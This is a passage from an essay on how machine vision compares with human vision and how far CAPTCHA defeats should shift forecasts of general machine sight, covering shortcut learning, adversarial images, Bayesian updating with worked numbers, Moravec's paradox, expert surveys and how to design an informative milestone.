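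When the team then changed the drawings, the network still did well with curved outlines and extra distracting lines, but its accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing when the lines changed colour or thickness. People scored 90.5% with white lines instead of black ones. The network therefore failed to show transfer parity, which suggests that it had not learned what a closed outline is.

Funke and colleagues tested whether the task had a shortcut by training another network that could process only small patches of the image, 33 pixels on each side. It could not trace a whole outline, yet it was close to 90% accurate. The distracting lines were all at least 32 pixels long, so a shorter line with a loose end was a reliable sign of an open outline.

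The restricted network failed on a set of drawings in which the distracting lines were also short. ResNet-50 did well on them, so it must have relied at least partly on something other than the restricted network's shortcut. The experiment shows that a high score doesn't prove a machine uses a human-like method, and that a machine isn't necessarily using a shortcut just because one exists.

CAPTCHAs may allow shortcuts too. A solver that relied on roads to find cars would often be right in street photographs, and one that reads text may come to depend on the usual letter spacing.

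Retraining can change which cues a machine uses. Many networks trained on ImageNet classified the cat with elephant skin as an elephant because they relied on texture more than shape. When Geirhos and other colleagues retrained such networks on pictures whose textures no longer helped identify the object, the networks began to rely on shape, as people do. The networks had already been able to use shape, but ordinary photographs had not required it.

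### Adversarial images

Adversarial images, which are designed to make a machine give a wrong answer, seem to show clearly that machines see differently from humans. They can lead a network to make mistakes that no ordinary observer would make. Firestone's examples include a picture of an orange that one network classified as a power drill after tiny changes to the image, and a pattern of bars and swirls that another network labelled with high confidence as a crossword puzzle.

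People and networks label pictures under different conditions. A network trained on ImageNet has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't label a picture as just a pattern. Zhou and Firestone gave people the same constraint by showing them the strange patterns with a short list of labels, such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel", "starfish" and "school bus". People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. They could partly work out which label the network would choose, so its choice was not as arbitrary as it looked.

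A network receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person sees the picture through a screen and an eye, both of which lose detail. Some of the tiny changes to a photograph that fool networks are too small to appear on an ordinary screen. Elsayed and colleagues therefore made adversarial images to fool networks fitted with a model of the human retina. To make these networks label a cat as a dog, the changes had to give the cat visibly dog-like features. People who saw the altered image only briefly also tended to call it a dog.

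These experiments weaken the case that adversarial images reveal an entirely alien kind of vision, but much of that case remains. Doing better than chance with a handful of labels is much easier than picking "crossword puzzle" from a thousand. Funke and colleagues note, based on another team's work, that the choice of images and labels also matters a great deal. The cat that fooled people was a special case, designed to fool something like a human eye. Firestone agrees that this approach may not explain away every difference. A program that mistakes an orange for a power drill because of changes nobody can see is still relying on something people don't use.

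### Differences that disappear under fair conditions

Funke and colleagues recommend five precautions for anyone who compares people with machines. Researchers should try to isolate the feature they are studying and test people and machines under matching conditions. They should not assume that a method that works is the only one that could, and they should check whether a finding holds in other settings. They should also resist judging every system by human standards.

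Matching the conditions reversed at least one well-known finding. Ullman and colleagues had cropped and blurred photographs until people could only just recognise the object. When they reduced such an image slightly further, the share of people who recognised it fell by an average of 71 percentage points, a drop that would take 90% recognition down to about 19%. The drop was only 14 points for computer vision programs, and the team concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the programs lacked.

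But they had found the critical images by testing people. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a network, cropping each photograph until the network could only just recognise it. On those images, the network's drop was 0.99. People and the network needed different details, but losing a small detail could stop either from recognising an object.

Firestone had chosen another finding as an example of a difference that survives fair testing. In a study by Kim and colleagues, nine networks did little better than chance at judging whether two abstract shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial. Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a larger network, on 28,000 examples of each problem, and it reached high accuracy on all of them, so the earlier failure was mostly due to the networks' small size rather than a fundamental limit. With only 1,000 examples, ResNet-50 still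 did worse on same-or-different problems than on others. People need few examples, but they also have a lifetime of visual experience.

### The dispute over models of human vision

Some scientists have proposed neural networks as the best available models of human vision. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reject this view in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They accept that networks classify photographs very accurately and predict human errors and brain activity better than other models do, but argue that these successes don't establish which features of an image a network uses.

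Bowers and colleagues mainly criticize the benchmarks. One experiment, for example, presented objects as both photographs and line drawings to test how much recognition depends on shape. Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates how closely networks resemble the brain, averages over both conditions and so loses the comparison the experiment was designed to make. A network could predict the average well while relying on texture. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one feature at a time and check whether people and networks respond alike. They say that when researchers have done this, networks have accounted for almost none of the findings of psychology.

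Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept many of the individual failures of deep neural networks (DNNs) but object to the conclusion. They argue that any difference between people and networks is only "a snapshot in time", and that several differences had already shrunk. Networks used to cope badly with distorted images and rely on texture, but by 2023 some matched people on many distortions and some relied on shape about as much as people do. It is also unsurprising that a network trained to name objects in still photographs fails other psychological tests. On many of those tests, every older model that works on actual images also fails.

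The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, a 2023 review by Wichmann and Geirhos, calls networks "promising" but "not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects. *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), the reply from Bowers's team, says everyone agrees that networks will play an important role in modelling human vision. The two sides still disagree, largely about what a model is for and how to judge its resemblance to people.

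Bowers and colleagues have the better argument about method, because changing one thing at a time, as with the altered Adidas logos, can reveal a cause that isn't visible in a total score. But Wichmann and colleagues were right that the differences might not last. Three years later, four models had reached human levels of error consistency on silhouettes.

### When the process matters

If a program only has to read house numbers, and reads them correctly 99.9% of the time, its method matters little in practice. People don't trust a calculator less because it adds differently from the way they do. Richardson and colleagues argue that process is what makes behaviour intelligent, but they agree that a computer need not use the same steps as a brain, and they see value in having different kinds of intelligence.

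Different mistakes can even be an advantage. Suppose a person and a program check the same X-rays, and each overlooks 10% of the problems. If the program saw exactly as the person does, it would overlook the same problems and add nothing, so 10% would still get through. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1% of the problems. With a κ of 0.17, as in the earlier example, both miss 2.5%.

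The argument for examining the process is that it can help predict where good results will stop. The network that judged outlines with 99.95% accuracy would have seemed completely reliable to anyone who tested it only on thin black lines. Knowing which cue it used would have shown which changes were likely to make it fail. This matters most when nobody can test every situation in advance, as with a car that must recognise pedestrians in all kinds of clothing and weather.

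When a direct test is possible, it is usually better evidence than a guess based on how the solver works. For example, the simplest way to find out whether a solver can handle widely spaced letters is to test it on them. Studying how the solver works is most useful for deciding which of the many possible changes to test.

Human-like mistakes on one task also don't reliably predict human-like answers on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ with people on silhouettes, but when Athreya and Malladi also showed it sets of three objects and asked which was the odd one out, it made the usual human choice 40.4% of the time. A program that always picked the same position could have done so 39% of the time.

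## How far a CAPTCHA defeat should move a forecast

General sight here means transfer parity with people on nearly all the visual tasks they find easy, whether or not the machine works the way people do. A machine with general sight could beat nearly any CAPTCHA, so each defeat is some evidence that such a machine exists. The evidence is weaker the more likely the defeat was without such a machine.

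### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the best current machines have general sight. The forecaster then learns that a program trained on thousands of traffic-light grids can pass the CAPTCHA that uses them. The forecaster would have given this result a 95% chance if machines had general sight, and still a 60% chance if they didn't, because a program can learn one format without learning to see much else.

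Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 possible worlds that fit what they knew before the news, and machines have general sight in 20 of them. The defeat happens in 19 of those 20 worlds and in 48 of the other 80. Machines therefore have general sight in 19 of the 67 worlds that fit the news, or 28%, which raises the estimate by eight points.

Suppose instead that a vision-language model has passed a completely new family of puzzles zero-shot. The forecaster would again have given this a 0.95 chance with general sight, but only a 0.1 chance without it. This would happen in 19 of the 20 worlds with general sight and eight of the 80 without, so the estimate rises to 19 out of 27, or 70%.

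The same calculation works for any starting estimate if it is written in odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the news with general sight / probability of the news without it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The traffic-light program has a ratio of 0.95/0.6, about 1.6, and the zero-shot pass has a ratio of 9.5. A machine with general sight would be equally likely to achieve either result, so the ratios differ only because a machine without it would be more likely to match the traffic-light program's result than to pass zero-shot.

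### What decides the ratio

The next table adds three more invented cases.

| News | Probability with general sight | Probability without it | Estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program trained on the format passes | 0.95 | 0.6 | 28% |
| A model passes one new family of puzzles zero-shot | 0.95 | 0.1 | 70% |
| The same, but with many retries | 0.99 | 0.4 | 38% |
| A program solves 1% of the puzzles | 0.99 | 0.9 | 22% |
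| A model matches people on each of 20 new families | 0.8 | 0.01 | 95% |

Training on the format weakens the evidence most when examples are easy to produce, as they are for distorted text. Once a puzzle has been public for a year, a model may have trained on similar ones, so a pass should get a ratio closer to the traffic-light program's. Retries also weaken the evidence, because they help a weak solver much more than a strong one. The human baseline matters because people score so far above the usual 1% security threshold that reaching it is almost no evidence of human-level sight.

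A wide range of puzzles has the largest effect, since a specialised program might pass one new family by luck but not 20. The probability of passing with general sight also falls, to 0.8, because a machine that sees well could still fail one family by chance.

Several CAPTCHA defeats are usually not independent evidence. After one team has trained a program to pass a format, other teams can probably do the same whether or not general sight exists, so the later results have likelihood ratios close to 1. Multiplying the ratios of five results like the traffic-light program's as if they were independent would raise the estimate from 20% to 71%, which is too much.

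People hear mostly about the attempts that worked. In 2013 von Ahn told Newsday that stories claiming computers could break CAPTCHAs had appeared every six months since 2003. A forecaster who hears only that "AI has beaten CAPTCHAs" has therefore learned very little, because a story like that was almost certain to appear.

### Reading too much into a milestone

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any improvement in a program, however small, is progress along a continuous path to real intelligence. He borrowed the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and wrote about the fallacy in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats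 the comparison and gives examples of the fallacy: people hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM described its question-answering system Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems".

Vicarious used almost the same words about CAPTCHAs. Its co-founder D. Scott Phoenix told Newsday that the company wanted to show it could take "the first step toward a machine that works like a human brain". George told Scientific American that CAPTCHAs were a stepping stone to solving vision in general, and that an algorithm able to do that would be a general AI. When the method appeared in *Science* in 2017, he was more modest, calling it "definitely a small step" in Live Science's *Robot cracks captchas in minutes*. Three years later, George and colleagues wrote that AI was still not close to human intelligence in flexibility, versatility or efficiency.

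The company told Scientific American in 2013 that it did not expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028. A result can be called a step toward full AI almost regardless of when full AI is expected, so the word "step" is of little use in a forecast.

Dreyfus's analogy can also mislead, because some first steps do lead to much more capable systems. Mitchell's examples include the description of OpenAI's GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence", and its successors can now write software, hold conversations and answer questions about pictures. A more useful test is whether the same method keeps working on harder tasks. Mori and Malik's word matching could not be extended to puzzles that didn't draw their words from a dictionary. Training on pictures paired with text later produced models that could attempt many kinds of puzzle.

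Mitchell also warns about what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", names that imply a program has a human ability it may not have. The names of tests can mislead in the same way. After programs beat the human score on a set of questions about short passages, one publication reported in a headline that computers were getting better than people at reading, although the test covered only a limited version of that skill. "CAPTCHA" is a clear example because its full name includes "Turing test", and Vicarious headed its 2013 announcement "Vicarious AI Passes First Turing Test".

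#### AI-complete problems

The most extreme version of the mistake is to think that only a general intelligence could pass a CAPTCHA. Researchers informally call a problem AI-complete if they believe solving it requires intelligence as general as a person's. For years the usual examples included computer vision and understanding ordinary language, and people cited CAPTCHAs as a practical use for such problems.

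In the worked example, believing that only general intelligence can defeat a CAPTCHA would mean setting the probability of a defeat without it at zero. A single defeat would then raise any nonzero estimate to 100%. The belief was wrong about text CAPTCHAs, because specialised programs went on to read distorted text almost perfectly and nobody thought they had general intelligence.

Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science. Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would provide a fast method for all of them, but nobody has proved anything similar for CAPTCHAs and intelligence. The proof by von Ahn and colleagues shows only that a program that passes a test can be used to solve the particular image problem behind it.

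George's claim about vision in general is harder to dismiss, because understanding any possible picture might well require knowledge of almost everything people know. But a CAPTCHA tests only a small part of vision, so defeating one would not show that anyone had solved vision in general.

People still often conclude too much from a CAPTCHA defeat. In 2026 a developer named Chong built a tool that could pass reCAPTCHA on a single laptop. According to Live Science, he concluded that the premise that there are "tasks humans can do but machines can't" no longer holds. His tool is good evidence that reCAPTCHA's pictures no longer keep programs out. But it doesn't show that machines can do every task humans can, and in the same year leading models were still guessing at puzzles made of moving dots.

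### Treating a failure as a lasting limit

Critics of over-optimism can themselves be too pessimistic. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, says Dreyfus had explained why a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since learned to play it, so Dreyfus was too pessimistic if Papert, his opponent, reported him fairly.

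The Vicarious announcement drew a similar response from Popular Science. *CAPTCHA is Dead, But the AI Winter Lives On* called it a stunt and proof that the AI winter, a long freeze in funding and interest, was "still raging". The article was right that the software could do only one thing about as well as a person, but it was badly wrong about the winter, because deep learning had already transformed object recognition. It also praised Watson's work in hospitals as an example of real artificial intelligence, but Watson later became a standard example of a system that did well in demonstrations and failed in practice.

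Parts of Mitchell's paper are also out of date. In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation among the things hardest for machines, but by 2026 judges in a Turing test had picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. She was also right that the self-driving cars promised for 2020 had not arrived, but some now carry passengers on public roads. A missed deadline is evidence against the people who set it, but it doesn't show that what they predicted is impossible.

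Models have improved even faster on visual benchmarks. The best models closed most of their gap with adults on BabyVision in seven months, and ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to fully solved in eight. The weaknesses shown by the first scores were therefore not permanent.

In the zero-shot test of a new family, how far a failure should lower the estimate depends on how often a machine with general sight would also fail. If such a machine would almost never fail, a failure occurs in only one of the 20 worlds with general sight, against 72 of the 80 without, so the estimate falls from 20% to about 1%. But if time limits and awkward software would stop such a machine 40% of the time, a failure occurs in eight of the 20 worlds, and the estimate falls only to 10%.

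Even when a test is fair, a failure shows only how the machines that took it performed. To forecast how next year's machines will do, we also need to know how fast scores are rising and what is holding them back.

In September 2026 Schneier compared Mythos 5's struggle with a CAPTCHA to unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had passed all 48 levels of a game made of CAPTCHA-like puzzles. "It's hard to know what to believe right now," he wrote. Neither observation should move a forecast far. Mythos 5's struggle was a single episode in which the model also had trouble with a new browser window, and the Astra reports don't include details of the software, the retries or the human scores.

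### Moravec's paradox

Forecasters would not have to wait for test results if they could predict which tasks machines will find hard. The best-known rule for doing so comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to develop senses and movement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people see too well to notice how difficult seeing is.

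CAPTCHAs relied on the same contrast, since reading warped letters is easy for people and was once very hard for programs. By Moravec's rule, machine vision should have arrived late.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the rule. A proper test would take a fair sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers mostly talk about tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, because those are interesting. They ignore the many tasks easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and the many hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving out those two groups makes the remaining tasks seem to follow a law. An earlier essay, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes much the same point but still treats the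 observation as useful.

Narayanan's best example is vision. People cited it as proof of Moravec's paradox until deep learning greatly improved object recognition in about 2012. The main scientific ideas had existed since the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but researchers had not yet thought of running them on graphics chips. Much of the delay was therefore due to hardware, and someone reasoning from evolution could not have predicted when it would end.

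Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* defends a narrower version, in which a task should be hard for machines if the ability is old and being better at it greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Evolution has had both the time and the pressure to refine such abilities, which include perception and movement. Basic communication is also old, but it faced less pressure for most of its history, so this version does not predict that it will be as hard for machines.

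This is a reasonable account of why vision took decades, but it is too coarse to forecast when machines will reach a particular visual milestone. Naming a bus and following one line through a tangle both rely on ancient visual abilities, and people find them easy. Machines were good at naming objects by the mid-2010s but still did badly at some line puzzles in January 2026.

A more useful guide is how easily developers can train a machine on the task. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts extrapolating from past results with reasoning from basic facts, such as how much training data exists and how hard it is to tell a machine whether it has succeeded. CAPTCHAs are unusually favourable on both counts, at least when software draws the puzzles, because websites need puzzles that can be generated and marked automatically. Machines should therefore master CAPTCHAs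 earlier than other visual tasks that people find equally easy, and a forecaster who treats CAPTCHAs as typical of vision will predict success on those other tasks too early.

### The intervals between milestones

The history of CAPTCHAs gives a short series of dates.

| Date | Result | Time since an earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Mori and Malik's program reads up to 92% of one text CAPTCHA | |
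| 2014 | Google's network reads the hardest reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy | 11 years after the first text result |
| 2016 | Cheap deep-learning tools solve about 70% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles | |
| 2024 | Plesner and colleagues' program solves them all | 8 years after the first image result |
| 2025 | General models try about 20 kinds of puzzle, and the best solves 40% in May and 61% in December | 11 years after near-perfect text, 1 year after near-perfect images |

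For both text and image CAPTCHAs, scores took about a decade to go from good to nearly perfect. A general model that could attempt many formats arrived 11 years after the nearly perfect specialist for text and one year after the one for images. Someone forecasting general solvers from the 2014 result alone would have had no way to choose between those two intervals.

The last stage is also unfinished. In *Can AI agents fool CAPTCHA tests like humans do?*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models that had to operate a web page themselves. Success varied sharply by CAPTCHA type, fell when the page was cluttered, and collapsed when the models had to produce a valid record of their actions as well as the right answer.

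Reported accuracy on CAPTCHAs has not risen steadily. Vicarious's 2017 model, trained on a handful of clean letters, read reCAPTCHA's text far less accurately than Google's network had three years earlier. A graph of the best scores would leave out the 2017 result, although a forecaster could learn more from it about how well training transfers to unfamiliar images.

One case like this can show that machines may master a format many years before they can handle a variety of formats, but not how long the gap usually is. The intervals are also not really separate measurements, because the arrival of deep learning in about 2012 affected every later date in the table.

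The ImageNet photographs are a second case. A program got five guesses at what each photograph contained, and its answer counted as correct if any guess was right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that machines took 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, in 2012, and only three more to pass the level of a trained one, in 2015.

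If this pattern were general, a forecaster should expect little warning between machines matching a beginner and beating an expert. But the estimates of both human levels are uncertain. The untrained level was the median of five people, the researchers and some friends, who scored between 74% and 89% with no time limit. AlexNet, the 2012 network, scored 84.7%, above the median but below the best of the five. The trained level came from one person who had practised on the categories. The 14 years are counted from a 1998 network, which predates ImageNet by more than a decade, but AlexNet came only two years after the first ImageNet contest.

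Machines may not have passed people at image recognition in 2015. The supposed crossing date depended on how answers were marked. ImageNet has many fine categories, such as breeds of dog, so a person can lose marks for not knowing a breed despite seeing the dog clearly. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* cites a later study that allowed several correct labels per picture and scored objects separately from living things. The median person got 99% and the best model 95%, apparently on the objects alone.

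Sudden advances are rarer than they seem. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, found that AlexNet, though famous as a sudden breakthrough, was not more than ten years ahead of the existing trend. That trend is a weak standard because it rests on only two years of contest results, and the finding doesn't rule out a jump of several years.

### How actual forecasts fared

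*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones. None was a CAPTCHA, but a few involved perception. The table gives the date by which the combined forecast put the chance of success at 50%.

| Milestone | Wait from mid-2016 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy place as well as a typical person | 7.8 years | 2024 |
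| Recognise a new kind of object after one labelled picture, as well as a typical person | 9.4 years | Late 2025 |
| Watch a short video of a scene and make a realistic one from a very different angle | 11.6 years | 2028 |
| Prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal | 43.4 years | 2059 |

The solver that Salman and Bicakci described in September 2026, less than a year after the date forecast for recognizing new objects, usually learned a new kind of object after one or two encounters. The forecast therefore seems nearly right, but the solver worked on reCAPTCHA's grids, and the milestone requires recognition in a wide variety of real scenes. The milestone's wording is also outdated. Grace and colleagues gave the example of a platypus, but any large model has now trained on many pictures of platypuses, so a test today would need an invented object.

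These researchers expected perception to come decades before advanced mathematics, the reverse of what Moravec's rule suggests. Mathematics still seemed distant in 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

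Success on narrow tasks does not always lead researchers to expect general machine ability sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers gave earlier dates for many milestones than researchers had in 2016, including 2034 instead of 2059 for an AI-written bestseller. Yet among people from the 2016 survey who answered again, the date for machines that outperform people at every task moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was small, so the delay may be chance, but it is consistent with treating narrow success as weak evidence about general ability.

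The wording of a question can change these forecasts more than news does. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half of the participants for the year when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and the combined answer was 17 years away. They asked the other half how likely this was by certain years, and those answers implied 34 years. The two answers differ by 17 years, while the combined forecast had moved 13 years closer since 2022, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

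Forecasts about specific benchmarks have a mixed record. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who took the project's 2025 survey were about right on benchmark scores as a group. A panel of experts was less accurate about a set of hard programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter, though later sets could be harder. Neither result is about vision, but they suggest that a year's progress on a familiar test is easier to predict than several years', and that experts should allow for their forecasts being too slow as well as too fast.

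### Writing a milestone that would be informative

"By 2029, AI will solve CAPTCHAs as well as people" would be a poor milestone. Some programs already meet it on some puzzles, and others could fail it for reasons unrelated to sight. A better one would follow these rules:

1. Use new puzzles and keep them private until the test. Choose the kinds because people find them easy, before trying them on any model.
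2. Give people and the machine the same puzzles, with the same time limit, number of tries and marking. Record how many people solve each puzzle as well as their average.
3. State the set-up in advance, including the model, the instructions, the image size, the software around the model and whether it may run code.
4. Set a pass mark for each kind of puzzle. An average of 90% over 20 kinds could hide two on which the machine scores zero.
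5. Name a date and someone who will run the test.
6. Before the test, write down how likely a pass would be with general sight and without it.

The individual human results matter because puzzles that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers quoted in MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* argue that progress towards human-level vision is hard to judge without controlling for image difficulty. A model might match the human average by doing very well on easy pictures, but still do worse than people on pictures that need a second look.

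The test should also measure the skill that the milestone describes. For a milestone about sight, the machine should be able to answer by naming a choice, so that a badly aimed click does not count as poor vision. For a milestone about operating websites, the test should include clicking, as in the experiment by Song and colleagues.

Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year of choosing to try. This definition is a sensible way to ask experts for an opinion, but nobody can check their answers unless a laboratory attempts the task.

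Writing down the probabilities protects the forecaster from hindsight bias. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, observes that when a field moves quickly, it is hard to remember what seemed impossible a few years earlier. Someone who has just seen a machine pass a test will be tempted to decide that it was easy all along.

The number of puzzles also matters. Suppose people score 90% on each of 20 kinds, and the milestone requires a machine to score at least 85% on every kind. With 50 puzzles of each kind, a machine whose true accuracy is also 90% would pass all 20 only about 7% of the time, because it would probably score below 85% on at least one kind by chance. With 200 of each kind, it would pass about 80% of the time.

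A milestone for 2029 could therefore test one named model, without a code interpreter or special training, on 20 new kinds of puzzle, with 200 puzzles of each kind. To pass, the model's first-try score would have to be within five percentage points of people's on every kind. If a machine without general sight had a 1% chance of passing, a pass would raise the estimate from 20% to 95%, as in the last row of the table of invented cases, and a failure would lower it to about 5%.
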